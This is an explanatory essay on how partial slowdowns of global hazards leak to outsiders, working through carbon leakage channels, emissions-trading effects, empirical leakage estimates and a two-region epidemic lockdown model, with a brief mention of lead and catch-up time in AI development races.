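# Leakage and displacement when only some actors slow a global hazard

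## What leakage is and how it is measured

Leakage is the movement of a harmful activity from places that restrict it to places that do not. When the US government restricted logging in the old-growth forests of the Pacific Northwest, annual timber harvests there fell by about 2.1 billion board-feet (a board-foot is the volume of a plank one foot square and one inch thick). *Time to fix the biodiversity leak* (Balmford, Ball and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the same restrictions raised softwood harvests elsewhere in North America by about 1.7 billion board-feet.

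The pattern can arise with any hazard that several actors produce and that can harm everyone, such as greenhouse gases, epidemics, laboratory work with dangerous pathogens and the race to build advanced AI. A **covered actor** is a country, region, company, laboratory or funder that takes part in a slowdown. An **outsider** can produce the hazard but does not take part. The value of a partial slowdown depends on what outsiders do, and in particular on what they do because of the slowdown.

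The climate report *Land Use, Land-Use Change and Forestry* points out that leakage can be large and predictable, so the word is a little misleading because it suggests a dripping pipe. In the logging case, leakage came to four fifths of the original cut.

### Remainder, displacement and re-entry

Suppose the world produces 100 units of some hazard a year, 40 from covered actors and 60 from outsiders. The covered actors cut their total from 40 to 20. Some of the work they give up moves abroad, and the outsiders' total rises from 60 to 64.

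| Source of the hazard | Without the slowdown | With the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Covered actors | 40 | 20 |
| Outsiders: uncovered remainder | 60 | 60 |
| Outsiders: displacement | 0 | 4 |
| World total | 100 | 84 |

The **uncovered remainder** is the hazard that outsiders would have produced even without the slowdown, here 60 units. **Displacement** is the extra hazard that outsiders produce because covered actors slowed, here 4 units. Anyone who concludes from the outsiders' 64 units that the slowdown merely moved the problem is wrongly attributing the 60 units to it. Ending the slowdown would leave those 60 units in place and raise the world total from 84 back to 100. Covered actors overstate the slowdown's effect when they report a cut of 20, because displacement reduces the global cut to 16.

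**Re-entry** is the return of a hazard from outsiders into a covered area. It matters for infections, which cross borders with the people who carry them. Suppose the units are cases of a disease, and three of the 64 people infected outside travel into the covered area. On the day they arrive, the world total is still 84, but the covered area has 23 cases instead of 20, and each newcomer can start a new chain of infection. The slowdown did not cause this either. Sixty of the 64 would have been ill without it, so nearly all of the travellers would have come anyway, and hardly anyone would have noticed them among the 40 local cases there would have been.

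Remainder and displacement are easily confused in policy debates. Kiuila, Wójtowicz and colleagues (2014), in *Economic and environmental effects of unilateral climate actions*, simulated a tightening of the European Union's climate target for 2020 and found that emissions elsewhere would rise by 22 percent of the extra European cut, leaving 78 percent of it as a net global reduction. They also called the EU's unilateral action "doomed to fail" as a solution to the global problem, because the EU would produce only 11 percent of world emissions in 2020. That objection is about the remainder, and would be just as strong without leakage. If the EU stopped emitting altogether, and the leakage rate stayed at 22 percent for so deep a cut, world emissions would fall by roughly 8.6 percent. Leakage would reduce the possible gain by about 2.4 percentage points, while the 89 percent of world emissions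 produced outside the EU would be beyond the reach of its own cuts even with no leakage.

The right response also depends on this distinction. Adding participants shrinks the remainder, but if a rule aimed at relocation would stop displacement, adding participants for that purpose takes more resources than necessary. Neither measure prevents infected travellers from spreading disease.

### The leakage rate

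The **leakage rate**, L, is the increase in hazardous activity among outsiders divided by the reduction among covered actors. Climate economists use the same ratio for carbon dioxide, and the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate change, gives it as the standard definition (IPCC 2007). In the example above, L is 4/20, or 0.2. In the Pacific Northwest, it was 1.7/2.1, or about 0.81. A rate of one fifth is realistic for climate policy. In the model in *The carbon border adjustment mechanism is inefficient in addressing carbon leakage*, Europe's carbon price cuts emissions by 588.9 million tonnes at home and raises them by 119.1 million elsewhere, a leakage rate of 20.2 percent.

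The leakage ratio is hard to measure because both of its numbers are differences from a world that did not happen. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, define it as the change in emissions outside the climate coalition divided by the fall in emissions inside it, with both changes taken between a scenario with the policy and one without. The IPBES glossary entry for *leakage effect* likewise counts only the increases that the policy induces, through prices, production, consumption, land use or trade, so a rise in outsiders' emissions caused by their own economic boom is not leakage.

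A badly chosen baseline can badly distort a leakage rate. Kiuila and colleagues got their 22 percent by comparing two scenarios that differed only in how strict the European target was. They then recomputed the rate for the same policy against business as usual, with no climate action anywhere, while still treating the EU as the only region that acts. The result was minus 177 percent, because other industrialised countries also had targets in the policy scenario and the calculation wrongly counted their cuts as an effect of the EU's policy.

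Outside a model, nobody can observe what would have happened without a restriction, and how hard L is to estimate depends on how the activity moves. In what conservation scientists call activity-shifting leakage, the people affected by a restriction move their activity elsewhere, as when loggers leave a protected forest for the one next to it. Market leakage works through prices. When one place produces less timber, the price rises and other producers cut more, perhaps on another continent and perhaps some years later. Balmford and colleagues describe an assessment of 423 protected areas in East Africa in which forest loss in the surrounding buffer zones was often above the regional average, particularly around national parks that had slowed deforestation inside their boundaries. That looks like activity-shifting leakage, though they warn that cause is hard to establish even there. For market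 leakage, most researchers rely on economic models of how buyers and sellers respond to prices. Balmford and colleagues are cautious about precise estimates from any of these methods, and the delay alone is a reason to agree with them, because a rate measured soon after a restriction starts can miss most of the eventual leakage.

L can also be negative. **Negative leakage** occurs when the slowdown reduces outsiders' hazardous activity, for instance because they copy a cleaner technique that covered actors had to develop. Not all sources use the signs this way. UN-REDD's *Leakage*, a glossary page from the United Nations programme on deforestation, says that leakage can be "positive", meaning welcome, when good practice spreads beyond a project.

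### Relative danger and the net reduction

**Relative danger**, k, is how dangerous a unit of activity is in the place it moves to, divided by how dangerous it was in the place it left. For a tonne of carbon dioxide, k is 1, because the place of emission makes no difference to the climate. If the unit is a tonne of steel, k is the carbon released by making it abroad divided by the carbon released by making it at home, which can be well above 1. Either unit works, as long as the difference in emissions per tonne of steel is counted only once. For laboratory work or AI development, k depends on the precautions people take where the work ends up.

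The net effect follows in three steps. Let R be the reduction among covered actors. By the definition of L, outsiders increase their activity by LR. Each of those units is k times as dangerous as the units that disappeared, so the added danger is LRk. Subtract it from the original reduction:

**net reduction = R − LRk = R(1 − Lk)**

With R = 20, L = 0.2 and k = 1, this gives the 16 units in the example. If the work moved to places with poor safeguards, raising k to 3, the net reduction would be 8 units.

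The product Lk determines how a slowdown changes the global hazard. When Lk is below 0, outsiders cut back too, and the hazard falls by more than the covered actors' own cuts. Between 0 and 1, the hazard still falls, but by less than those cuts. At 1 it does not change, and above 1 it rises.

Balmford and colleagues illustrate an Lk between 0 and 1 and an Lk above 1 with two hypothetical programmes, each of which turns 1,000 square kilometres of farmland back into natural habitat. They assume that other countries replace the whole lost harvest, so L is 1 and the net effect depends on k. The Brazilian programme takes over soy fields. The replacement soy comes mainly from Argentina, the United States, Paraguay, Uruguay and China, where farming generally threatens fewer species, so the programme probably still does good. The British programme takes over land that grew wheat, barley and oilseed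 rape. The replacement imports come mostly from countries with richer wildlife, and the losses abroad exceed the gains at home. *Conservation in wealthy nations may worsen global biodiversity loss, study finds* (2025), a Mongabay news report on the work, describes the harm from such British rewilding as five times greater. If this compares losses abroad with gains at home, Lk is about 5 and the net reduction is about −4R. The analyses are deliberately simple, and full replacement of the harvest is the assumption least favourable to the programmes. Even so, with a k of 5, L would have to fall below 0.2 before the British programme did any good.

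In general, a slowdown backfires once k exceeds 1/L, which is about 1.24 for the Pacific Northwest. If a board-foot cut elsewhere in North America did a quarter more damage to wildlife than one cut in the old-growth forest, the restrictions increased the total damage. Cutting elsewhere probably did less damage, since old-growth forest is hard to replace, but the harvest figures alone cannot show this.

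Because of leakage, covered actors have to give up 1/(1 − Lk) units to get one unit of net reduction, as Kiuila and colleagues note for carbon, where k is 1. That is 1.25 units when L is 0.2, and more than five at the leakage rate for logging.

L depends on both the policy and the model's assumptions. In the European simulation, it rose from 22 to 28 percent as the target became stricter, and it jumped to 102 percent when the modellers doubled a single parameter, which sets how readily importers switch between foreign suppliers. IPCC (2007) also cautions that a single ratio cannot cover the whole range of effects that one country's policy has on others. L leaves out re-entry and does not show when any effect occurs.

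### Time gained, and four ways in which contributions combine

Tonnes of carbon, infections, laboratory accidents and AI capabilities have no common unit, but a slowdown in any of them can be measured by **time gained**, the delay it causes in the harmful event or threshold compared with no slowdown. This is also the quantity that matters to anyone who hopes to use the delay, whether to develop a vaccine or to make a technology safer. The same net reduction of 16 percent produces very different delays, depending on how the actors' contributions combine.

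The harm from greenhouse gases depends on their accumulated total, and a tonne adds the same amount to that total whoever emits it. If a dangerous level is 1,000 units away, the world reaches it in 10 years at 100 units a year. Cutting emissions to 84 units a year delays this by 1.9 years.

Because every case can produce further cases, removing 16 of 100 cases once sets the epidemic back only slightly. If cases double every week, the remaining 84 grow back to 100 in less than two days. A covered area gains substantial time only if it lowers the growth rate and keeps it low, and re-entry then strongly affects how long the gain lasts.

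Each laboratory that works with dangerous pathogens adds to the chance of an accident. A single accident can cause the harm, without any stock building up first. The economist Li Gan's arithmetic for AI catastrophes in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also applies here. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives a probability of about 11 percent over a year. Lowering that hazard by 16 percent raises the average wait for an accident from 100 months to about 119, but the accident could still happen next month.

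If the danger begins when anyone builds a certain kind of AI system, the world's total effort hardly matters. A 16 percent cut that falls on companies far from the front may gain no time, and however long the front-runner waits, the time gained is limited by when the first outsider builds the system. Three quantities matter more. The **lead** is how long ago the front-runner was where the follower is now. **Catch-up time** is how long the front-runner could stop completely before the follower draws level. It can be longer than the lead because of **diffusion**, the part of the follower's progress that comes from the leader's knowledge rather than its own research, which shrinks as the gap closes. Gan uses a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Both numbers are inputs from a scenario, not estimates of any real country, and reproducing them in the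 model requires attributing 81 percent of the follower's initial progress to diffusion.

The idea that it matters how individual contributions combine comes from the economics of public goods. Nobody can be kept from enjoying a public good, and one person's enjoyment does not use it up. Protection from a global hazard is an example. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Jack Hirshleifer's 1983 article added two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, just as a dyke protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest single contribution counts. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a correction to that article, also describes a range of cases between the sum and weakest-link rules, in which small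 contributions weigh more than large ones.

The economist Scott Barrett applied this to relations between states in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), which has chapters on single best efforts, weakest links and aggregate efforts, and another on mutual restraint, meaning what states ought to agree not to do. A review of the book, also titled *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), sets out the examples clearly: one capable country can deflect an asteroid for everybody, eradicating polio requires every country to take part, and stabilizing the climate requires most of the large emitters to do so. *Global Public Goods* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2021), a survey of the field since then, lists the rule of combination among the four properties that define such goods.

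In Hirshleifer's terms, building a dangerous technology is a best-shot problem, because a single success is enough. Restraint is therefore a weakest-link good, and the world gets only as much of it as the least restrained capable actor provides. Hirshleifer's rules also leave out timing. They describe how much of a good is available, but the course of an epidemic or a race depends on how fast things grow and how far behind each actor is.

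**Coverage** is the share of the hazard, not of the actors, that the slowdown applies to. For a hazard that adds up across actors, the world's percentage cut is coverage times the depth of the cut times (1 − Lk), which in the running example is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 16 percent. The formula does not include the number of signatories, which can be a misleading measure of participation. Monaco and Montenegro can stay out of a climate treaty without consequence, as Anomaly remarks, while the Kyoto Protocol bound 38 wealthy countries and left more than 150 others, some of them very large, free to emit. If a single poor country harbours the last cases of polio, an agreement among all the other countries covers none of the remaining hazard. In a race, one outsider close behind the front-runner can matter more than every other company in the industry.

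## How climate rules shift emissions to other countries

Economists know more about carbon leakage than about the leakage of any other hazard, because some governments have charged firms for their emissions for two decades while others have not. Many of the governments that charge use an emissions trading system. The government caps the total emissions of a group of firms, issues permits up to the cap, and makes each firm hand in one permit for every tonne it emits. Firms can buy and sell permits, so carbon has a price. In *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026) cite a count of 38 such systems in 2025, which covered about 23 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

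Emissions can shift from that 23 percent to the rest through several channels. These channels have different causes, and a remedy for one often does not fix another.

### Production and investment

When a government charges its steelmakers for carbon, a mill must raise its prices or accept a lower profit. If it raises prices, some customers at home and abroad switch to mills in countries without a carbon price, and those mills burn more coal to fill the orders. If it accepts the lower profit, its owners have less reason to build their next furnace in the same country and may build it abroad, where it will emit carbon for several decades. Trade can shift within months, while investment takes longer to move and is harder to bring back. Economists call these two effects the competitiveness channel.

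How much production moves depends on transport costs, energy's share of the product's price, and how readily buyers change suppliers. Modellers express that readiness as a number called the Armington elasticity, and the results of the European simulation by Kiuila and colleagues were very sensitive to it.

Electricity is an extreme case because kilowatt-hours are interchangeable. California has its own carbon market, and a group of northeastern US states caps power plant emissions under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. Chen and colleagues cite a model in which higher emissions elsewhere offset 45 percent of California's cut. In the northeast, the replacement power came mainly from gas-fired plants just outside the capped region. Gas emits less carbon than coal, so where it replaced coal power, the relative danger *k* of each kilowatt-hour was below 1 and the shift still reduced emissions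 somewhat.

Emissions trading systems often exempt small firms, and Chen and colleagues describe models in which output shifts within a country to exempt firms that pollute more. They also report a simulation in which leakage through the competitiveness channel falls from 28 percent to 3 percent when China joins the EU's effort. China has a huge market and much energy-intensive industry, so its participation leaves few places for production to move.

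### Cheaper fuel for outsiders

A carbon price can raise emissions abroad even if no factory moves. When covered countries burn less oil, coal and gas, sellers have fuel left over and the world price falls. Drivers, power stations and factories elsewhere then burn more.

The size of this effect depends on how producers react. Let covered countries cut their fuel use by R tonnes. For every dollar that the price falls, outsiders burn *a* extra tonnes and producers extract *s* fewer. The price keeps falling until the two responses together equal R, so outsiders take up this fraction of the cut:

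**L = a/(a + s)**

If producers respond three times as strongly as foreign buyers, L is 0.25. If they produce the same quantity at any price, *s* is 0 and L is 1, so outsiders burn every tonne the covered countries stop burning. If a small fall in price closes many mines and wells, L is close to 0. Branger and Quirion regard the supply response as decisive for this channel, but they could not include it in their statistical comparison of leakage models because most modellers had not published the value they used.

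Several studies find that more carbon leaks through fuel prices than through the movement of production. This limits what governments can achieve with border charges on the carbon in imports, which may keep steelmaking at home but do not stop the world price of coal from falling. It also changes which outside countries matter most. Recruiting a large manufacturer such as China would do the most to reduce leakage through production, while a modelling study in the review by Chen and colleagues concludes that recruiting a large fuel exporter would do the most to reduce leakage through fuel prices.

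Switching between fuels adds a complication. Chen and colleagues describe an American estimate of 42 percent leakage. The researchers who made it warned that the true total might exceed 100 percent. As US power stations replaced coal with gas, American coal exports and world gas production rose.

### Fuel sold ahead of the rules

The owner of an oil field can sell a barrel now or leave it in the ground to sell in fifteen years. If the owner expects strict climate rules to lower the later price, selling now becomes more attractive. When many owners sell early, extraction rises, the current price falls, and the world burns more fuel before the rules take effect. Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, trace this idea, called the **green paradox**, to the economist Hans-Werner Sinn.

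The green paradox shifts emissions earlier and could occur even if every country adopted climate rules. It happens more easily when only some countries do, because the others remain free to burn the fuel that is sold early. The size of the effect is unclear. Owners have a strong incentive to sell early when they would otherwise lose large future profits, as with oil that is cheap to extract, but a weak one when a coal mine barely covers its costs. Selling sooner also requires spare capacity in wells, pipelines and ports. Misch and Wingender mention the green paradox only as a possibility, and their estimates of leakage do not include it.

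### Permits freed under a shared cap

A country inside an emissions trading system can make an expensive extra cut without changing total emissions. For example, when Germany closes a coal plant that emits a million tonnes a year, the plant's owner no longer needs its million permits. If the cap stays the same, those permits go on sale, and a cement works in Spain or a power station in Poland buys them and emits the million tonnes instead. Economists call this the **waterbed effect**, because pushing down one side of a waterbed raises the other.

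Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2021), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, combine it with ordinary leakage between members of the same system. After closing the plant, Germany would import more electricity from its neighbours even if the permit price never moved. Let L be this internal leakage rate, and let W be the share of the remaining cut that the permit market undoes. Then:

**cut in total emissions = local cut × (1 − L) × (1 − W)**

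W is 1 under a fixed cap, where the extra effort achieves nothing, and 0 under a simple carbon tax, which has no permits to free. The EU's system has been somewhere in between since a reform in 2018. When firms hold more than 833 million unused permits, the EU withholds some permits from auction and eventually cancels many of them. A permit that a closed coal plant frees early therefore has a good chance of being cancelled. Perino and colleagues put W at 0.21 for a cut made in 2020 and 0.53 for one made in 2025. W reaches 1 in 2030, when they assume the surplus will drop below the threshold.

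The table applies their formula to five national policies. The last two columns give the cut in total European emissions as a percentage of the domestic cut.

| Policy | Internal leakage rate | Cut made in 2020 | Cut made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch minimum carbon price for electricity | 85% | 12% | 7% |
| The same minimum in the Benelux countries, France and Germany | 61% | 31% | 18% |
| German exit from coal power | 55% | 36% | 21% |
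| Dutch tax on air passengers | 50% | 40% | 24% |
| German support for renewable power | −50% | 119% | 71% |

The Netherlands taxed departing air passengers from July 2008 to July 2009, and Amsterdam's Schiphol airport lost nearly two million passengers. About a million extra Dutch passengers flew from foreign airports instead, many of them just across the border in Belgium and Germany.

The percentages for 2020 and 2025 depend on the EU rules of 2021 and on when the surplus ends, which published estimates put between 2022 and the late 2030s. The differences between policies are more reliable than the percentages themselves. A country that reduces its own coal power imports more electricity from its neighbours, whereas adding wind and solar power also replaces imported electricity from coal and gas.

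A cut announced years in advance can even increase total emissions. If a government says it will close its coal plants in ten years, firms expect permits to be cheap by then and save fewer of them now. The surplus shrinks, so the EU cancels fewer permits. As in the green paradox, people respond to a future restriction by emitting more today.

### Clean technology and other negative leakage

Cheaper clean technology can reduce emissions in countries that have no climate policy. A carbon price or subsidy elsewhere raises demand for wind turbines, solar panels and batteries, so manufacturers build larger factories, gain experience and cut their costs. Once a solar farm is cheaper than a coal plant, these countries will build solar farms to save money.

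The spread of clean methods to other countries may be the most valuable effect of a partial slowdown, but few studies have measured it. Chen and colleagues found no evidence on it in the after-the-fact studies they reviewed, and suggest this may be because each step of the spread takes time. Misch and Wingender consider such effects notoriously hard to measure and doubt that governments should count on them. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, an OECD working paper by Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu (2025), provides some indirect evidence. When a country tightened its carbon taxes or emissions trading, its imports grew and became more carbon-intensive, whereas support for technology tended to make imports less carbon-intensive. The latter result is consistent with clean methods spreading to suppliers abroad, but buyers may instead have switched to suppliers that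 were already cleaner.

Other kinds of negative leakage work within companies or through markets for labour and capital. Firms under the carbon caps of Tokyo and the neighbouring prefecture of Saitama also reduced emissions at their facilities outside the caps. In some theoretical models, firms that pay for carbon use more workers and machines in place of energy. This raises the cost of both for firms that don't pay for carbon, which then produce less.

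### The time a partial cut buys

Because carbon dioxide accumulates, a limit on warming amounts to a fixed budget of emissions. Call the remaining budget B and the world's yearly emissions E. Without a slowdown the budget lasts T0 = B/E years. A slowdown that lowers world emissions by a fraction x stretches it to B/(E(1 − x)) years, which is T0/(1 − x). Subtracting T0 leaves the delay:

**time gained = T0 × x/(1 − x)**

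The fraction x equals coverage times the depth of the cut times (1 − L), because k is 1 for a tonne of carbon dioxide.

If countries with 30 percent of world emissions cut theirs by half and the leakage rate is 15 percent, world emissions fall by a fraction x = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.1275. A budget that would have lasted 20 years then lasts about 2.9 years longer (20 × 0.1275/0.8725). The table compares this case with others.

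| Case | Coverage | Leakage rate | x | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial slowdown | 30% | 15% | 0.1275 | 2.9 years |
| No leakage | 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 3.5 years |
| Twice the coverage | 60% | 15% | 0.255 | 6.8 years |
| Every country | 100% | none possible | 0.5 | 20 years |

Stopping all leakage would add about seven months to the delay from the partial slowdown, while bringing in every other country would add 17 years. In this example, incomplete coverage therefore shortens the delay by more than twenty times as much as leakage does, although leakage gets most of the attention in arguments about unilateral climate policy. As the third row shows, doubling coverage more than doubles the delay, because each further cut stretches a budget that the world is already using more slowly.

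The outsiders' large share of world emissions, 70 percent in the example, also makes clean technology promising. If cheaper technology cut their emissions by a little over 3 percent, it would cancel the 15 percent leakage. A cut of about 14 percent would bring the leakage rate to roughly −50 percent and double the time gained to 5.8 years.

The formula assumes that emissions would otherwise stay level and that the cut starts at once and lasts until the budget is gone. A temporary cut gives a much shorter delay. If the covered countries held their cut for ten years and then returned to their old emissions, they would save 10 × 0.1275, or about 1.3 years' worth of world emissions, which would delay the end of the budget by as long. Early fuel sales shorten the delay. If fuel owners' fear of a coming rule raised world emissions by 2 percent for five years, the world would use up an extra tenth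 of a year's emissions before the rule began.

### Leakage rates in economic models

Branger and Quirion pooled 310 estimates of leakage from 25 modelling studies dated 2004 to 2012. Without border charges, the mean leakage rate was 14 percent, close to the 15 percent in the example, and estimates typically lay between 5 and 25 percent. With border charges, the mean was 6 percent, and some estimates were negative. After allowing for other differences between the two groups of estimates, Branger and Quirion attributed a reduction of about 6 percentage points to the charges themselves.

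Europe produced about 15 percent of world emissions in 2004. A coalition of China and all the industrialised countries except Russia would have covered 71 percent, and its leakage rate is estimated to be about 7 percentage points lower than if Europe acted alone.

Chen and colleagues found a higher mean leakage rate than Branger and Quirion did, at 27 percent across 25 modelling studies, with a range from −8 to 90 percent. Each 10-point increase in the coalition's coverage lowered the rate by about 4.7 points, more than three times the effect that Branger and Quirion found.

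The two reviews reach opposite results on which kind of model gives higher leakage. A general equilibrium model simulates a whole economy, with all its markets adjusting to each other, while a partial equilibrium model covers one industry or a few. Branger and Quirion found that leakage was about 6 points higher in general equilibrium models, probably because most of the partial equilibrium models in their sample left out the fuel-price channel. Chen and colleagues found that leakage was 17 points lower in general equilibrium models. Many of the partial equilibrium models in their sample covered electricity or heavy industry, where production moves easily.

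The average therefore depends heavily on which studies a reviewer includes, and Chen and colleagues warn against applying their 27 percent figure to any particular trading system. The agreement among older models may also be less meaningful than it looks. Branger and Quirion note that modellers compare their results with the published literature and can adjust their settings, which may bring the estimates closer together. They predicted 17 percent leakage if Europe acted alone, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7 to 27 percent.

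The disagreement over leakage rates makes a fairly small difference to the time gained. In the example, raising the rate from 15 to 27 percent reduces the delay from 2.9 years to 2.5.

### Leakage after real policies

The largest measured effects come from the Kyoto Protocol. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), the economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated how much carbon foreign producers emitted to make each country's imports. An earlier version, described in their VoxEU column, covered 38 countries and 12 sectors from 1995 to 2005. It combined trade records with input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from every other.

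Countries with binding Kyoto targets imported about 8 percent more carbon from countries without targets than they otherwise would have, and the carbon intensity of those imports rose by about 3 percent. These estimates come from a gravity model, a standard tool that predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the obstacles between them.

The 8 percent is not a leakage rate. Misch and Wingender report that Aichele and Felbermayr got a leakage rate of around 40 percent by combining their import results with their earlier estimate of Kyoto's domestic effect.

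A later presentation, Felbermayr (2018), reports the starker result that Kyoto reduced emissions within the committed countries but did not change their carbon footprints, meaning the emissions caused by what they consume. Because countries that accepted Kyoto targets may have differed from others from the start, the analysis used their ratification of the treaty on the International Criminal Court, which reflects a government's willingness to accept international commitments but should have no effect of its own on carbon emissions. An unchanged footprint would mean that emissions from imports had offset the entire domestic cut, but a test that detects no change cannot rule out a modest one, so the result is compatible with a leakage rate well below 100 percent.

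Critics' more basic objection to the Kyoto results is that each target applied to a whole country, so researchers cannot compare industries that faced the target with industries in the same country that did not. Anything else that changed a country's trade in those years could look like an effect of the treaty. Some critics also find it unclear how the treaty would have caused the leakage.

Misch and Wingender avoid part of this problem by studying energy prices, which differ between industries. They reason that a tax on energy affects a factory much as a carbon price does. Their data cover 21 sectors in 38 countries from 2005 to 2015, and their method controls for anything that affected a whole country, or a whole sector worldwide, in a given year. When energy prices in a sector rose by 10 percent, its emissions fell by about 5.2 percent and the carbon in its exports fell by about 3.2 percent,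 while the carbon in imports hardly changed.

They turn these numbers into leakage rates by adding the carbon a country stops exporting to the extra carbon it imports, then dividing by the cut in its own emissions. The carbon in US exports is only about 9 percent of emissions from the sectors they study, so even a large loss of exports is small compared with the domestic cut, and the US leakage rate is 7 percent. For Austria, the export share is 57 percent and the leakage rate is 38 percent. The average leakage rate across countries is 25 percent. Fifteen western European countries acting together have a rate of 15 percent, because much of what one of them loses goes to another. These rates exclude the fuel-price channel, which would raise them, and the spread of clean technology, which would lower them.

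Hemmerlé and colleagues also found large differences between countries and industries when they applied a gravity model to 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median leakage rate was only about 3 percent, but small open economies and industries such as basic metals had much higher rates, and the mean was 14 percent. Another OECD working paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, covers cement and steel in 140 countries. Its rough calculation suggests that leakage through trade offset about 13 percent of domestic emissions cuts.

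Studies of emissions trading systems have mostly found less carbon leakage. Branger and Quirion noted in 2013 that nobody had yet detected it in data from actual policies. Chen and colleagues, with more studies to draw on, combined 13 estimates of the effect on international trade and found an average increase of 3 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They found no clear sign that companies in general moved emissions to subsidiaries outside the regulated area, although firms in China's regional pilot schemes did.

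Investment is the exception, as trading systems clearly increased it outside the regulated area across 25 estimates from four studies. The size of this effect is not a leakage rate, because some of the researchers counted new subsidiaries and did not measure emissions. In China's pilots, the shift was visible within about three years, at an average carbon price of only 5 dollars a tonne.

### Why models and measurements differ

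Models made before a policy usually predict more leakage than researchers find afterwards, partly because the modelled policies are stricter than the ones governments introduced. In the first three phases of its trading system, the EU gave vulnerable industries large numbers of free permits, and for many firms energy was a small part of total costs. A steelmaker with enough free permits is unlikely to lose customers or move abroad because of the policy. That such firms stayed is weak evidence of what they would do if they had to pay a high price for every tonne they emitted.

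Measurements also miss leakage that reaches every country at once, because researchers usually detect a policy's effect by comparing countries, industries or firms that it affected with others that it did not. If European climate policy lowers the world price of coal, it becomes cheaper for buyers in both India and Brazil, so comparing the two countries does not reveal the leakage. Most general equilibrium models include this channel. Leakage can therefore be well above zero even when the trade data show none.

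Misch and Wingender found that leakage came mainly from lost exports. If European steel becomes more expensive, for example, a customer in Turkey may buy Russian steel instead, and the emissions from making it don't appear in Europe's imports. They suggest that overlooking this leakage may explain some of the low estimates in earlier work. They also note that a small change in trade does not prove a low leakage rate, because the domestic cut may have been small too. If a weak policy reduces domestic emissions by one million tonnes and moves 300,000 tonnes abroad, the change in trade will be hard to notice, but the leakage rate is 30 percent.

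Many models assume that capital cannot move between countries, so they leave out the response for which Chen and colleagues found the clearest evidence. Most also describe the economy at a single point in time, so they cannot represent a clean technology becoming cheaper as more people use it. The first omission makes leakage look too low and the second makes it look too high, and nobody has good numbers for the net effect.

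Model estimates and measurements agree best on electricity in the United States, where the product is uniform, power lines already cross the border of the regulated area, and the effect appears quickly. Elsewhere, model estimates seem to be the better guide to a strict policy without free permits, while measurements seem better for policies as mild as those governments have tried. For a large group of countries, most of the evidence puts leakage between 5 and 30 percent. In the example with a 20-year budget, that range means a delay of 2.3 to 3.3 years.

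## Regional lockdowns with open borders

Infections multiply, unlike tonnes of carbon dioxide. One infection abroad can become a thousand within weeks, and travellers can bring some of these into a region that had its own outbreak under control. Imported cases can therefore undo a regional lockdown even if the lockdown displaces no infections.

The **reproduction number**, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. Epidemiologists often count time in generations, a generation being the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. If R is 1.5, 100 cases lead to 150 in the next generation and 225 in the one after. If R is 0.7, they lead to 70 and then 49, and the outbreak dies out. A lockdown reduces contacts to push R below 1.

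### Two linked regions

Suppose two regions have equal populations, and one locks down and lowers its R to 0.7 while the other stays open with an R of 1.5. People in both have 95 percent of their contacts in their own region and 5 percent across the border. R depends on where a contact happens, so someone from the locked region who visits a bar in the open one spreads the disease as easily as the locals do. To keep the calculation short, assume everyone infected in a region lives there.

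If the locked region has x cases and the open region has y, the next generation is:

**locked region: 0.7 × (0.95x + 0.05y) = 0.665x + 0.035y**

**open region: 1.5 × (0.05x + 0.95y) = 0.075x + 1.425y**

The table starts with 100 cases in each region. Its last column gives the locked region's cases if nobody could cross the border.

| Generation | Open region | Locked region | Locked as share of open | Locked region, border sealed |
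|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| 2 | 219 | 52 | 24% | 49 |
| 4 | 453 | 39 | 8.6% | 24 |
| 6 | 928 | 51 | 5.4% | 12 |
| 8 | 1,895 | 90 | 4.8% | 6 |
| 10 | 3,867 | 179 | 4.6% | 3 |

After several generations, both regions grow by the same factor g, and the locked region's cases settle at a fixed fraction f of the open region's. Setting y to 1 and x to f in the two formulas gives g = 1.425 + 0.075f for the open region and gf = 0.665f + 0.035 for the locked one. Substituting the first into the second leaves a quadratic equation:

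**0.075f² + 0.76f − 0.035 = 0**

The equation's positive solution is f = 0.046, so g is about 1.43. The locked region has 4.6 percent as many cases as the open region. It must grow by a factor of 1/0.046 to reach the open region's present number, so it is ln(1/0.046)/ln(1.43), or about 8.6, generations behind.

Without any lockdown, cases in both regions would have grown by a factor of 1.5 per generation. Half the population has cut transmission by more than half, but joint growth has fallen only to 1.43. The average of the two reproduction numbers, 1.1, would be a very poor forecast of joint growth because nearly all the cases are soon in the open region. Even the small reduction is mostly because the open region's residents have 5 percent of their contacts in the locked-down region, where the disease spreads less easily.

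A stricter lockdown would barely slow the epidemic across the two regions. If the locked region halved its R again, to 0.35, joint growth would fall from 1.428 to 1.426. If the open region instead reduced its R from 1.5 to 1.3, joint growth would fall to 1.24, and reducing it below about 1.05 would end the epidemic in both regions. Hsieh, Van Den Driessche and Wang (2007), in *Impact of Travel Between Patches for Spatial Spread of Disease*, derive general inequalities between the reproduction numbers of separate regions and that of the combined system.

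The locked region still benefits a lot from its lockdown. R there stays at 0.7, but cases fall for four generations and then rise, so residents may conclude that the lockdown has stopped working. From the eighth generation on, slightly more than half of the region's new infections come directly from contact with people from the open region.

The gain also disappears quickly once the lockdown ends. Suppose the locked region has 4.6 percent of its neighbour's cases when it reopens, and R is then 1.5 everywhere. At that growth rate, the region starts 7.6 generations behind its neighbour. But infected visitors keep arriving, and they now set off growing outbreaks. Five generations later, the region has 30 percent of its neighbour's cases and is only three generations behind.

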